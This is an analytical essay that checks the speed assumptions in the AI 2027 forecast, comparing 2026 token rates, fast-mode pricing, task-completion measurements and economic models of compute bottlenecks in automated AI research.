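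Two other considerations suggest higher speeds. Dean estimates the model's size by multiplying an estimated 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o by the square root of 1,000, then rounds the result up from 6.3 trillion to 10 trillion. Without the rounding, the early-2027 copies would run at 270 tokens per second. He also doesn't account for using a small model to draft tokens, which by Erdil's estimate could double the speed at no extra cost. Latency would also slow the model less, because the chips would exchange results once for several tokens.

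So the figure of 230 could be too high by a factor of two to four, or too low by a factor of two. The larger errors come from long contexts and slow links between chips, and a company could address both by designing its models and data centres for automated research.

### Token rates in 2026

Steinhardt found that in April 2023 GPT-4 wrote about 8 tokens per second and GPT-3.5 about 27. He also timed a family of open models on a single chip and found that speed fell with model size raised to the power 0.6, close to the square-root relationship in Erdil's analysis.

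Several sources give rates for newer models. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models through their public interfaces, gives figures for OpenAI's flagship in *GPT-6 Astra* and recorded a slightly higher one in September 2026. It also measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on three cloud providers. The figures for Claude Opus 5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro come from the news articles *Claude Debuts Another Opus* and *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*. The newsletter article *The Sol Also Rises* gives approximate rates for two services that charge extra for speed, one of them for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The last row is the maximum rate OpenAI advertises for a service on specialised chips.

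| Model and service | Tokens per second | Divided by the forecast's 230 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, standard | 50–54 | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 5, standard | 53 | 0.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | 45–54 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, standard | 78 | 0.3 |
| Codex, fast | about 100 | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, fast | about 150 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 3.3 |

At standard speed, the leading American models of 2026 generate about 50 tokens per second. That is half the rate Dean assumed for 2024 and a fifth to a quarter of his figure for early 2027. They are about six times as fast as GPT-4 was in April 2023, but no faster than Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. These rates don't show how fast the companies could run their models, because each company chooses a speed that suits its customers and its costs.

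These rates are hard to adjust for size because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how large GPT-6 Astra is. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. If Dean's model used all of its parameters for every token, it would do 200 times as much arithmetic per token as DeepSeek's. If the best models of 2027 are as sparse as DeepSeek's, arithmetic won't limit them, and Dean's chips could run them faster or run more copies than he forecast.

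Erdil's results allow a rough check on Dean's speeds. In Erdil's analysis, a model's speed rises only with the cube root of the chip's reading speed, whereas in Dean's formula the two rise in proportion. Dean's chip reads 200 times as fast as an H100 and 90 times as fast as Nvidia's B200, the chip he expected companies to use most in 2025 and 2026. The cube roots of 200 and 90 are about 5.8 and 4.5, so a model that runs at 50 tokens per second on current chips would run at roughly 225 to 290 on Dean's, in the lower half of his range of 230 to 430. A model four times as large would run half as fast. Erdil calls these scaling laws far from exact, but they suggest that Dean's speeds are plausible on his chip if the model isn't much larger than those of 2026.

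### What companies charge for speed

Some companies now sell the choice between speed and copies. Anthropic offers a fast mode for several models. According to its documentation page *Fast mode*, this runs the same model in a different configuration, generating tokens at up to 2.5 times the standard rate with no change in capability.

Anthropic launched fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 at $150 per million output tokens, six times the standard price of $25, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. For Claude Opus 4.8, released later that year, the fast price was $50 and the standard price was still $25, according to *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode*. *Fast mode*, Anthropic's guide for users of its coding tool, lists fast prices of $40 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $80 for the more expensive Claude Fable 5.2.

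If the price of a token reflected only the chip time it takes, charging twice as much for 2.5 times the speed would mean half the total output and a fifth as many copies. Steinhardt's rule gives a similar result, with about 1.6 times the cost per token and a quarter as many copies. On the same assumption about price, the original price would have meant a fifteenth as many copies. The extra charge for speed fell much faster than chips improve, so at least the original price probably had more to do with scarce capacity, or with what customers would pay, than with the cost of providing speed.

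Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging and other work where someone is waiting for the answer, and standard speed for long tasks that the model does on its own. Automated research consists largely of such long tasks, so a company that followed this advice would run its automated researchers slower than Dean expects. But customers usually care about the price of each task, while a company racing to build better AI may care more about how soon a chain of tasks ends.

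### Chips built for speed

The fastest service in the table uses chips from Cerebras, which makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced that GPT-5.6 Sol would run at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times its standard speed. Cerebras (2026) gives the same maximum. Both companies have an interest in reporting a high figure, and a maximum isn't an average, but even half of it would exceed Dean's estimate for early 2027. A large company can therefore already run a leading model at the speeds in AI 2027.

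It is unclear whether OpenAI could run hundreds of thousands of copies that fast. It limits access to the service and, according to *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode*, chooses customers based on how well their work fits and how much capacity it has.

Wafer-sized chips are fast because they keep the model in the small, fast memory that other chips use only for caches. The Cerebras chip in Dean's forecast reads 21,000 terabytes per second, 29 times as much as his imagined chip, but it holds only 44 gigabytes. Dean's 10-trillion-parameter model alone would fill 114 of these chips, which he estimates cost $2 million to $3 million each. Each copy's context would take up more than half of another chip. If all the context had to stay on the wafers, 300,000 copies would need about 170,000 of them, costing $340 billion to $510 billion, compared with $2.4 billion for Dean's own 4,000 chips.

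## From tokens per second to tasks completed

Forecasts of automated research depend on how long a model takes to complete a task, such as fixing a bug or building a training pipeline. Knowing that the model writes 400 tokens per second is not enough to determine this. AI 2027 estimates this time by converting token rates into multiples of human thinking speed, and copies of a model into a smaller number of workers that finish tasks 30 times as fast as the best human.

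### Ten words per second

If a person thinks at 10 words per second, a copy running at 400 tokens per second is 30 times as fast if a token is three quarters of a word, and 40 times as fast if it is a whole word. AI 2027's documents don't specify which ratio applies. A chart in *AI 2027* marks human thinking speed at 10 words per second on an axis of tokens per second, as if the two units were the same, and Dean never states a conversion rate.

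That difference is small compared with the uncertainty about the estimate of 10 tokens per second for human thought. People speak at two or three words per second and read at about four, so a forecaster who based the figure on speech might choose 3. Another might choose 30, arguing that most human thought never becomes words, as when a programmer sees at a glance that a piece of code is wrong. The table shows the speedup each choice implies for a copy running at 400 tokens per second.

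| Assumed human rate, words per second | Multiple if a token is a word | Multiple if a token is ¾ of a word |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 133 | 100 |
| 10 | 40 | 30 |
| 30 | 13 | 10 |

The same machine is 10 or 133 times as fast as a person, depending on two conventions. Neither affects how soon it finishes anything. If the AI spends all its time generating tokens one after another, then

task speed multiple = human time for the task × token rate / tokens the AI needs.

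This formula doesn't include the rate of human thought. Suppose a task takes a person eight hours. To be 30 times as fast, an AI must finish in 16 minutes, during which a copy running at 400 tokens per second generates 384,000 tokens. If the task needs fewer tokens than that, the copy is more than 30 times as fast. At 50 tokens per second, roughly the standard speed of the leading American models in 2026, the limit is 48,000 tokens.

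AI 2027's assumption about human thinking speed implies that a person thinks 288,000 words, or 384,000 tokens, in eight hours. An AI's thinking speed multiple therefore equals its task speed multiple only when it uses as many words on a task as a person supposedly thinks while doing it. Counting the tokens an AI uses on tasks with known human completion times would be a better basis for a forecast than guessing how many words a person thinks.

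### Where the superhuman coder's 30 comes from

Kokotajlo and Lifland define a superhuman coder as one that completes tasks 30 times as fast as people, so the figure of 30 is not a measurement. A forecaster can estimate how long AI companies will take to get from an AI that codes as well as people to one that does so 30 times as fast.

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) made such an estimate in *Timelines Forecast*, the part of AI 2027 that predicts when the superhuman coder will arrive. They estimated how many months of progress, at the pace of 2024, separate an AI that can do the work at human cost and speed from one that is 30 times as fast and cheap enough to run in the required numbers. Lifland's median is 6.9 months and Jurkovic's is 6. Forecasters from FutureSearch, a company that contributed to the document, put the gap at 13.5 months. All three estimates are very uncertain. Lifland's 80%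 interval runs from one month to four years.

These estimates rest mostly on prices. Lifland cites Epoch AI's finding that the price of a given level of performance typically falls about 50-fold a year. If a second of running time always costs the same, an AI that finishes a task in a thirtieth of the time also does it for a thirtieth of the cost. But prices also fall when a small model catches up with an older, larger one, and this doesn't make the work much faster. Lifland found that in the trends Epoch measured, speed rose only about 3.5-fold while prices fell 300-fold. At that rate, making an AI 30 times cheaper would make it about twice as fast.

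Lifland expects most of the speed to come from more capable models that need fewer tokens. He compares two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released four months apart, on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. The newer version generated tokens slightly more slowly (58 per second against 66) at the same price per token, but it matched the older version's performance for about a tenth of the cost. Since a second of running time cost nearly the same for both, the time needed must have fallen by a similar factor. Lifland gives this example less weight because later data suggested that the jump was unusually large, but it still shows that an AI can finish work much sooner even when it generates tokens more slowly.

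The FutureSearch forecasters considered a more demanding reading, in which the AI has to become 30 times cheaper and, separately, 30 times faster. That 900-fold improvement would take about three years if costs fell tenfold a year. They thought this reading was too pessimistic, partly because AI systems already worked faster than people. The disagreement matters when falling prices are used to predict speed, because an AI can be cheap enough to run in enormous numbers and still be slow.

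### From 200,000 copies to 50,000 workers

Kokotajlo and Lifland don't show how they convert 200,000 copies running at about 400 tokens per second into 50,000 agents working at 30 times human speed. They say in a footnote that the workforce is about 30 times the number of researchers they project for OpenBrain in 2027, which would be roughly 1,700 people. Both 50,000 and 30 are therefore just what the milestone requires, and Kokotajlo and Lifland seem to have chosen the conversion to fit the definition.

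Multiplying copies by speed shows the size of the discount. If a token is three quarters of a word, 200,000 copies at 30 times human speed do as much thinking as 6 million people. The 50,000 agents do as much work as 1.5 million people, so the conversion discards three quarters of the thinking. Counting each token as a word raises the first total to 8 million and the discount to about 81%. The footnote in *AI 2027* that allots eight copies to each coder implies a discount of seven eighths.

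Almost all of this reduction is in the number of workers rather than their speed. That split is doubtful because extra copies can make up for some kinds of wasted effort without adding time, but not others.

Parallel copies can best substitute for serial speed when time is lost to failed attempts. If an attempt at a task succeeds half the time, a single copy that keeps trying needs two attempts on average, which halves its speed. If four copies try at once, the chance that at least one succeeds in the time of a single attempt is 94%, and with eight copies it is 99.6%. These figures assume that the copies fail independently, but copies of one model tend to get stuck in the same places, so the real gain is smaller.

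The company also needs a way to recognise the successful attempt. An automatic score does this on RE-Bench, where Jurkovic estimates that keeping the best of several attempts is worth four to eight months of AI progress. A test suite can do the same for much ordinary coding. It is harder to decide which of four research plans is best, and a wrong choice may not show up for weeks.

Extra reasoning tokens delay finished work, and running more copies can't remove the delay when each step of the reasoning depends on the last. Dean assumes that OpenAI's 2024 models wrote eight tokens of reasoning for every token of answer. At that ratio, a copy running at 400 tokens per second produces about 45 tokens of finished text per second. People also think more than they write, so the ratio doesn't prove that the AI is wasteful, but it does show that the token rate is a poor measure of how quickly work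 gets finished.

### Waiting, checking and working at night

An AI coder also has to wait for its tools to compile and test code. Kokotajlo and Lifland exclude such "non-cognitive bottlenecks" when they define the speed of a superhuman coder, and Lifland and Jurkovic expect that companies can mostly work around compile times.

That may be true of compiling, since a company can buy faster machines or test only the part that changed. But once that time is excluded, a forecaster can easily leave a ten-minute test run out of both figures, because the progress multiplier includes waits for experiments but treats coding time as negligible. Such a wait hardly matters to a person who spends the day on a problem, but an AI that is supposed to finish in 16 minutes would lose most of its advantage after two or three of them.

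Human review can take longer still. In *AI 2027*, people need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one day. Suppose Agent-3 does 30 days of a person's work in a day, then has to wait three days for the check. OpenBrain, the company in the scenario, would get 30 days' work every four days, a speedup of 7.5. It avoids this delay by having the older Agent-2 help with supervision, while people look at only a small part of the output. The scenario's speed therefore depends on OpenBrain trusting AI systems to check each other, which a more cautious company might not do.

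Working hours, by contrast, increase the AI's advantage. An AI that runs day and night works three times as many hours as a person with an eight-hour day, and 4.2 times as many as a person with a 40-hour week. A job of 160 working hours takes that person four weeks. An AI that works 30 times as fast needs five hours and twenty minutes, which makes it 126 times as fast in calendar time.

Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge this in a footnote, saying that their AI researchers would arguably be 60 or 100 times as fast as people rather than 30. Both consider the extra hours less valuable than faster thinking, but Lifland would still raise one of their estimates of the progress multiplier by about 40%, while Kokotajlo would leave it unchanged. The extra hours help only when a job runs past the end of a human working day or other work is queued for the night, but an AI that gets stuck overnight and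 has to wait for a person's decision doesn't benefit from them.

### How long AI agents have taken

The best-known measurements of AI agents don't cover speed. METR's time horizon, for example, is the length of the tasks an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In spring 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon at 15 minutes, meaning that it succeeded about 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. The model itself may have taken two minutes or forty. A model whose time horizon doubles doesn't necessarily work any faster.

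Lifland and Jurkovic add the condition that the AI must finish at least as quickly and cheaply as a person. They argue that this wouldn't have changed METR's results, because METR spent less on running the models than the human work would have cost. The condition rules out very slow successes but doesn't show how fast the others were.

METR introduced RE-Bench in 2024 to compare people and AI agents given the same amount of time. Its seven tasks resemble the work of engineers at AI companies, such as writing a script to train a model or making existing code run faster. Participants improve a solution until their time runs out, and their progress is scored automatically rather than marked as a pass or fail. With two hours each, the best agents scored about four times as high as the human experts. With eight hours, the humans were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several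 attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents.

No single speed multiple fits these results, because the agents made progress immediately and then stalled, while people made most of their progress after they had become familiar with the problem. The agents were well ahead after two hours. On the five tasks that Lifland and Jurkovic use, the median human score was 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight.

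The FutureSearch forecasters point out that the agents checked their score 25 or 37 times an hour, depending on the agent, which is seven to eleven times as often as the human experts, who checked 3.4 times an hour. Much of the agents' success came from adjusting the starting solution until the score improved, which works well when checking carries no penalty. An agent can try things ten times as fast as a person without being any faster at finding the idea that the problem needs.

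By early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 on the same five tasks when Lifland and Jurkovic counted the best of several attempts within a total of 16 hours. The median person scored close to that in eight hours, so the AI did about as much in an hour as a person did in half an hour. If the model ran at about its predecessor's 58 tokens per second, it was thinking 4.4 times as fast as a person by AI 2027's measure. Its thinking speed relative to a person's was then almost nine times its relative rate of useful work.

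That is a larger discount than the four copies per worker in the takeoff forecast, and close to the eight in the scenario's footnote. Better models should waste less effort, so four may be reasonable for coding in 2027. Four is less justified for superhuman AI researchers, because their results are harder to check, but the takeoff forecast uses the same number for them. Also, the AI in this comparison matches a typical expert, while the milestones require it to match the best one.

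Lifland and Jurkovic analysed METR's data from early 2025 and found that AI systems completed ordinary tasks roughly five times as fast as people on average. Those tasks were mostly shorter than the ones in RE-Bench, and the AI didn't need many attempts to reach a human-level result. AI 2027's yardstick also gives a multiple of about five for a model running at 60 tokens per second. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the average covers many models and tasks, but it makes the yardstick look less arbitrary.

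Generating tokens faster doesn't speed up a whole task by the same factor if part of the task is spent waiting for something else, such as tests. Suppose a person needs an hour for a task and a model at 60 tokens per second needs 12 minutes, three of which go to running tests. A model at 400 tokens per second generates tokens 6.7 times as fast, so it cuts the other nine minutes to 81 seconds, but it still waits three minutes for the tests. It finishes the task about 14 times as fast as the person. If the tests had sped up by the same factor, it would have been 33 times as fast, which would just meet the definition.

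The measured speedup depends even more on which person the AI is compared with. METR's human times come from skilled people who were often new to the code they worked on. When such people tried to fix problems in METR's own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's staff. An AI that is five times as fast as a newcomer could therefore be anywhere from equally fast to less than a third as fast as someone who knows the code. The same adjustment would reduce the extrapolated speedup of 33 to between 2 and 7. A superhuman coder has to be 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, who presumably knows the code. Lifland expects the difference to matter less on long tasks, because a newcomer has time to learn, so the largest of these adjustments shouldn't be applied to month-long projects.

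### Large projects in 2026

A project from July 2026 shows how much agents can finish when the work divides well. One engineer supervised about 50 AI workflows that ported Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, in 11 days. Porting means rewriting a program for another language or system. The job covered 535,496 lines of code, or nearly 49,000 a day.

The AI project's speed multiple depends on a guess because there is no human time for the same job. If a programmer could port 200 lines a day, the job would take one person about 2,700 working days, making the AI project over 240 times as fast. Even a programmer who ported 1,600 lines a day would have taken 30 times as long. The project as a whole therefore easily passes AI 2027's mark when compared with one person. Dividing the first estimate among 50 workflows gives about five times human speed for each.

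Generating the code can't have taken much of the 11 days. At ten tokens per line and 50 tokens per second, a single copy could write all 535,496 lines in about 30 hours, and fifty copies could do it in under 40 minutes. The rest of the time must have gone to reading the old code, reasoning, testing, correcting mistakes and waiting. Doubling the token rate would have shortened some of these steps, but the calculation gives no reason to think it would have halved the project's duration.

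A port is also unusually easy to divide and check, because different agents can work on different files at once and the old program defines what the new one has to do. The supervising engineer couldn't have read 49,000 new lines a day carefully, so most of the checking had to be automatic. Researchers seldom have an existing answer to compare their results against, and their next experiment often depends on the last.

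OpenAI found in September 2026 that over half of its successful agent tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. The figure doesn't show how long the agents waited for help, but even modest waits would matter at the speeds in AI 2027. Suppose an AI can do an eight-hour human task in 16 minutes, but on half of these tasks it has to wait an hour for someone to answer a question. The average task then takes 46 minutes, which makes the AI about 10 times as fast as a person. Doubling its token rate would cut the average to 38 minutes, while halving the number of tasks that need help would cut it to 31.

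## What faster researchers achieve when experiment compute is fixed

Suppose a company's AI researchers finish every task 30 times as fast as its human staff did, with the same chips. A human with 30 chips for experiments can use 240 chip-hours in an eight-hour day. A researcher 30 times as fast does a day's thinking in 16 minutes, in which the 30 chips provide only eight chip-hours. The fast researcher therefore has a thirtieth as much compute per day of subjective time, which is measured by the amount of thinking done.

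If researchers think 30 times faster but their computing power is fixed, each day of thinking comes with a thirtieth of the usual computing power. A forecaster has to estimate how much worse research goes under that constraint. Nobody has run a research company that way, but human researchers can guess how they would manage with less computing power.

### From 30 times the speed to 7 times the progress

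Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that researchers with a tenth of their usual compute would progress at 40% of their usual pace, and extrapolate that with a thirtieth they would progress at 22%. If researchers work 30 times as fast and their compute stays fixed, they have a thirtieth as much compute for each day's worth of work. They would therefore progress 30 × 0.22 = 6.6 times as fast as before, which Kokotajlo and Lifland round to 7.

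There is a small slip in the extrapolation. If every tenfold cut leaves 40% of the pace, then the pace varies with compute raised to the power 0.4, and a thirtyfold cut leaves 26%. Kokotajlo and Lifland give this formula in a footnote but print the result as 22%. With 26%, progress is 7.7 times as fast. For a speed multiple *s*, the formula is

progress multiple = *s* × *s*^(−0.4) = *s*^0.6.

Doubling the speed of the researchers therefore gives about 1.5 times as much progress.

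The estimate of 7 is for a company whose current researchers all work faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure of 25 for the superhuman AI researcher also accounts for more copies and greater skill. Lifland would raise the 7 to about 10 because AI can work at night.

The 40% is a judgement based on two informal polls. In a Slack poll, AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would work with 10% of their compute. The median of six answers was 60% of their current speed, with a range of 20% to 100%. Two of the six answers came from one person, who expected theoretical research to continue at full speed and empirical research to go half as fast. In a Twitter poll, 185 people estimated how fast they would work with ten times as much compute. The median answer was between 1.2 and 2 times as fast, towards the upper end. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that researchers at leading AI companies probably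 depend on compute more than either group, so they lowered the 60% to 40%.

The table applies the power law to several of these answers.

| Pace left after a tenfold cut | Where the figure comes from | Pace left after a thirtyfold cut | Progress at 30x speed | Progress at 50x speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Lowest Slack answer | 9% | 2.8x | 3.2x |
| 40% | Kokotajlo and Lifland's assumption | 26% | 7.7x | 10.5x |
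| 50% | Slack answer for empirical research | 36% | 10.8x | 15.4x |
| 60% | Slack median | 47% | 14.1x | 21x |
| 100% | Slack answer for theoretical research | 100% | 30x | 50x |

In Kokotajlo and Lifland's case, going from 30 to 50 times human speed adds about a third to the progress, while going from the lowest Slack answer to the median multiplies it by five. The result depends much more on half a dozen people's guesses about compute than on which of AI 2027's two speeds is right.

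The Slack answers also suggest that a power law doesn't fit. If research kept 60% of its pace after a tenfold cut in compute, a power law would make it 1.67 times as fast with ten times the compute, but the median answer for that increase was 1.18. Researchers apparently expect to lose more from a cut than they would gain from an increase. Deeper cuts may then slow research more than the power law implies, in which case the mistaken 22% could be closer to the truth than 26%.

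Neither poll covers the time researchers spend waiting for experiments. Someone who loses nine tenths of their chips can run fewer experiments, and each takes as long as before. But for a researcher 30 times as fast, a three-day training run takes 90 days of subjective time. The company can shorten each run by giving it more chips and doing fewer runs at once, but only up to a point, because training steps must happen in order. The figure of 7 is probably too high for projects in which each experiment depends on the result of the last.

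### When only the coding gets faster

A superhuman coder mostly leaves the choice of experiments to people. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect it to speed up coding 100-fold. A factor of at least 30 follows from the definition of a superhuman coder, and the rest comes from having more coders, all as good as the company's best.

If coding takes a share *p* of the research loop and nothing else changes, Amdahl's law gives

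overall speedup = 1 / (1 − *p* + *p* / 100).

With coding at half of the loop, research goes 1.98 times as fast. For the fivefold speedup that Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast, coding would have to take 81% of the loop, and they don't claim that it does. They get most of their 5 from the ways in which abundant coding labour could make better use of the chips:

- The company can concentrate its chips on its most valuable project. If a human team went from 20% of the chips to all of them, it might go only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would have little useful to do while the team wrote code. With almost instant coding it might go 5 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate a gain of 1.5 to 3 times for research as a whole.
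- Teams can run smaller experiments where these are good enough, and do more of the research that needs little compute, for a gain of 1.2 to 2 times.
- AI coders can look for bugs before a run starts, watch it in real time and stop it once the result is clear, for another 1.2 to 2 times.
- Experiments can be more elaborate, testing more variables at once or ruling out more alternative explanations, for 1.1 to 1.5 times.

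Kokotajlo and Lifland then multiply by 0.8 to 1, because copies of one model share blind spots that a varied human team would catch. The product is 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10. It would be 1.9 with every factor at the bottom of its range and 18 with every factor at the top.

They settle on 5 after weighing two limitations of the calculation. It leaves out the help that a superhuman coder would give with choosing experiments, which would raise the figure. But the same method gives a multiplier of 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, which they consider too high. For the researcher, they instead adopt a multiplier of about 25, based on two other methods.

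The method's result of 417 is a good reason to distrust its result of 5.8. Multiplying the gains together assumes that each keeps its full effect after the others, but the gains partly come from saving the same compute. If a team has already shrunk an experiment to a tenth of its size, stopping it early saves much less. Kokotajlo and Lifland reject the method's result for one milestone but stay close to it for the other, where it is off by an unknown amount.

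Of the four gains, only the concentration of chips depends much on serial speed. Suppose a team spends four days coding for every one-day run. A coder 15 times as fast shortens the five-day cycle to 1.27 days, which is only 12% longer than the 1.13 days with a coder 30 times as fast. The other gains mostly need cheap, careful labour, so the figure of 5 would hardly change if superhuman coders turned out to be 15 times as fast as people rather than 30.

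Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, says its December 2025 model predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later than its old model did, in significant part because the new model predicts smaller speedups before that point.

METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* calculates that if researchers produce eight times as much code as before, their work as a whole is worth about 2.83 times as much. This figure barely depends on how well coding can replace other work, because two effects nearly cancel. If coding replaces other work badly, researchers will have moved time away from coding, so their code output per hour must have risen more than eightfold, but the extra code is also worth less. If coding replaces other work well, both effects reverse.

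The 2.83 figure measures research labour and excludes experiment compute. Treating it as a speed in Kokotajlo and Lifland's power law gives 1.9 times the progress. Even an eightfold rise in code would then fall just short of doubling the pace of research, unless the company also used the extra code to get more out of its chips.

### The argument from Amdahl's law

The essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects to the scenario's high multipliers. A discussion of the essay, *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, gives a numerical version of the objection. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, and AI becomes vastly superhuman at 150 of them and moderately superhuman at 40, but hardly better than people at the last ten. If those ten make up at least 1% of the work, research can go at most 100 times as fast.

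An obvious response to the discussion's title is that some of the 150 activities may be what holds human researchers back. The reply there is that the law isn't symmetric, because no gain in one step can make up for the time that another, slow step takes.

If the activities that AI can't speed up take 1% of the work, the multiplier can't exceed 100. This ceiling rules out the forecast multipliers of 250 for the superintelligent AI researcher and 2,000 for superintelligence, but not 5 for the coder or 25 for the superhuman AI researcher. Those activities would have to take more than 20% of the work to rule out 5, and more than 4% to rule out 25. A share above 20% seems plausible for the coder, since meetings and interpreting results could easily take that much of researchers' time.

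Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that better choices of experiment can make up for slow steps. They argue that if AI can choose experiments *N* times as valuable, the progress multiplier rises by a factor of *N*. They also expect synthetic data to reduce the need to collect data from people, one of the steps that critics call slow. In the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law*, one of the scenario's authors added that the forecast already accounts for these bottlenecks, though with great uncertainty.

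The discussion of the 200 activities concedes that excellent choices of experiment could compensate to some extent. A follow-up essay, *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, admits some misunderstandings, especially about what "superhuman AI researcher" means. Its author still finds very high speedups hard to accept but says this could be a failure of intuition.

The reply works best for the multipliers that have least to do with speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland raise the multiplier from 25 to 250 entirely through better research taste, with the AI's speed unchanged. A superhuman coder is only required to be good at implementing experiments, so its multiplier of 5 can't come from much better choices. It depends on how much computing power companies waste today for lack of coding labour, which Amdahl's law doesn't determine.

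### A formula with a ceiling

Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other, the constant-elasticity production function. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, applies it to AI research:

*Y* = [*α* *K*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*) *L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

*Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is compute and *L* is research labour, all set to 1 at the start. *α* is the weight of compute. *ρ* describes how well one input can replace the other, though many papers instead give the elasticity of substitution, *σ* = 1 / (1 − *ρ*). When *ρ* is below 0, *σ* is below 1 and the inputs are complements, so adding more of one helps little without more of the other.

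If compute and labour are complements, the formula puts a ceiling on *Y*. As *L* grows without limit while *K* stays at 1, the labour term shrinks towards zero and *Y* approaches *α*^(1/*ρ*). With equal weights, the ceiling is 32 at *ρ* = −0.2 and about 5.7 at *ρ* = −0.4. Research on the same chips could never go faster than that, however many AI researchers there were or however fast they thought.

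The table shows the pace of progress with equal weights. The columns for 30 and 1,000 times the labour apply the same formula.

| *ρ* | *σ* | 30 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5.5x | 32x | None |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 4.7x | 18x | 1,024x |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 4.1x | 10x | 32x |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.2x | 4.9x | 5.7x |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.9x | 2.0x | 2x |

At 30 times the labour, the pace is still far below its ceiling in most rows, and going from *ρ* = 0 to *ρ* = −0.2 lowers it by only a quarter. At 1,000 times, the same change cuts it by two thirds. A rough value of *ρ* is therefore enough to estimate what a 30-fold speedup achieves. But AI 2027 also has 30 times as many researchers, and the formula counts total labour without distinguishing faster researchers from more of them, so the larger multiples matter for its workforce as a whole.

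Kokotajlo and Lifland's power law sets *ρ* to 0 and gives compute a weight of 0.4, so progress has no ceiling as research speed increases. With that weight, 30-fold speed gives 7.7 times the progress when *ρ* is 0, 5.8 times when it is −0.2, and 4.4 times when it is −0.4.

The ceiling also depends heavily on the weight of compute, which gets less attention than *ρ*. Davidson assumes equal weights throughout, reasoning that companies badly want both more chips and more good researchers. Lowering the weight of compute from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the ceiling from 32 to 98 when *ρ* = −0.2.

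The Slack poll gives a more extreme example. The formula matches both of its medians (60% of the pace with a tenth of the compute, 118% with ten times as much) if *ρ* is about −0.6 and compute has a weight of only 0.12. The ceiling is then about 38, compared with about 3 for equal weights and the same *ρ*, and researchers who are 30 times faster make about 11 times the progress. Six answers are too few to determine two parameters reliably, but the example shows that a low *ρ* needn't imply a low ceiling.

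### Estimates of the elasticity

In a post that Forethought quotes, Epoch AI used Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American factories was 0.7, which is a *ρ* of about −0.4. Epoch argued that complementarity this strong would stop an acceleration driven by software alone before efficiency had improved tenfold, but acknowledged that it knew of no good estimate for AI research.

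Davidson had heard that economic estimates of *ρ* range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100. He gives several reasons for expecting AI research to be less constrained than these estimates imply. In the data behind them, the ratio of labour to capital often varies only about twofold, whereas automated research could increase labour by several orders of magnitude. Studies over longer periods find values closer to 0. One explanation is that companies eventually invent ways of working that suit the new mix of inputs, which fast AI researchers might do in days or weeks. There are also several routes to better AI, and a company can take whichever needs the least compute.

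Davidson adds that economists' estimates cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster. Smarter workers do seem different, because a better idea can replace many experiments, but the point is weaker for workers who are only faster. If researchers do thirty times as much thinking with the same compute for experiments, each day of thought gets a thirtieth as much compute, whether the extra thinking comes from faster researchers or from more of them.

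He chose his own range for *ρ*, between −0.2 and 0, mostly by judging directly which ceilings are plausible. After talking to researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour, he finds a maximum speed below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. This may be a sensible way to choose *ρ*, but the formula then adds little evidence about the ceiling, because *ρ* already reflects his beliefs about it.

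In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity from AI companies' behaviour. They collected staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They then measured how compute per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to staff. If compute and staff can easily replace each other, a company should respond to cheaper chips by buying many more of them per employee.

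In their basic model, *σ* is 2.58, so labour and compute are good substitutes and there is no ceiling on the progress that extra labour can bring. A second model replaces raw compute with the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest training runs, and *σ* falls to −0.10. Their theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more large experiments. With equal weights on labour and compute, researchers 30 times as fast would make progress about 12 times as fast in the basic model, and no faster in the second if *σ* is treated as zero.

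The two results differ because compute and large experiments changed price in opposite directions over the decade. A unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, but an experiment near the largest scale became more expensive because the largest models grew faster than chip prices fell. Companies spent more on compute relative to staff in both cases. In the basic model, they did so because compute had become cheaper, and in the other, because they couldn't do without experiments that had become more expensive.

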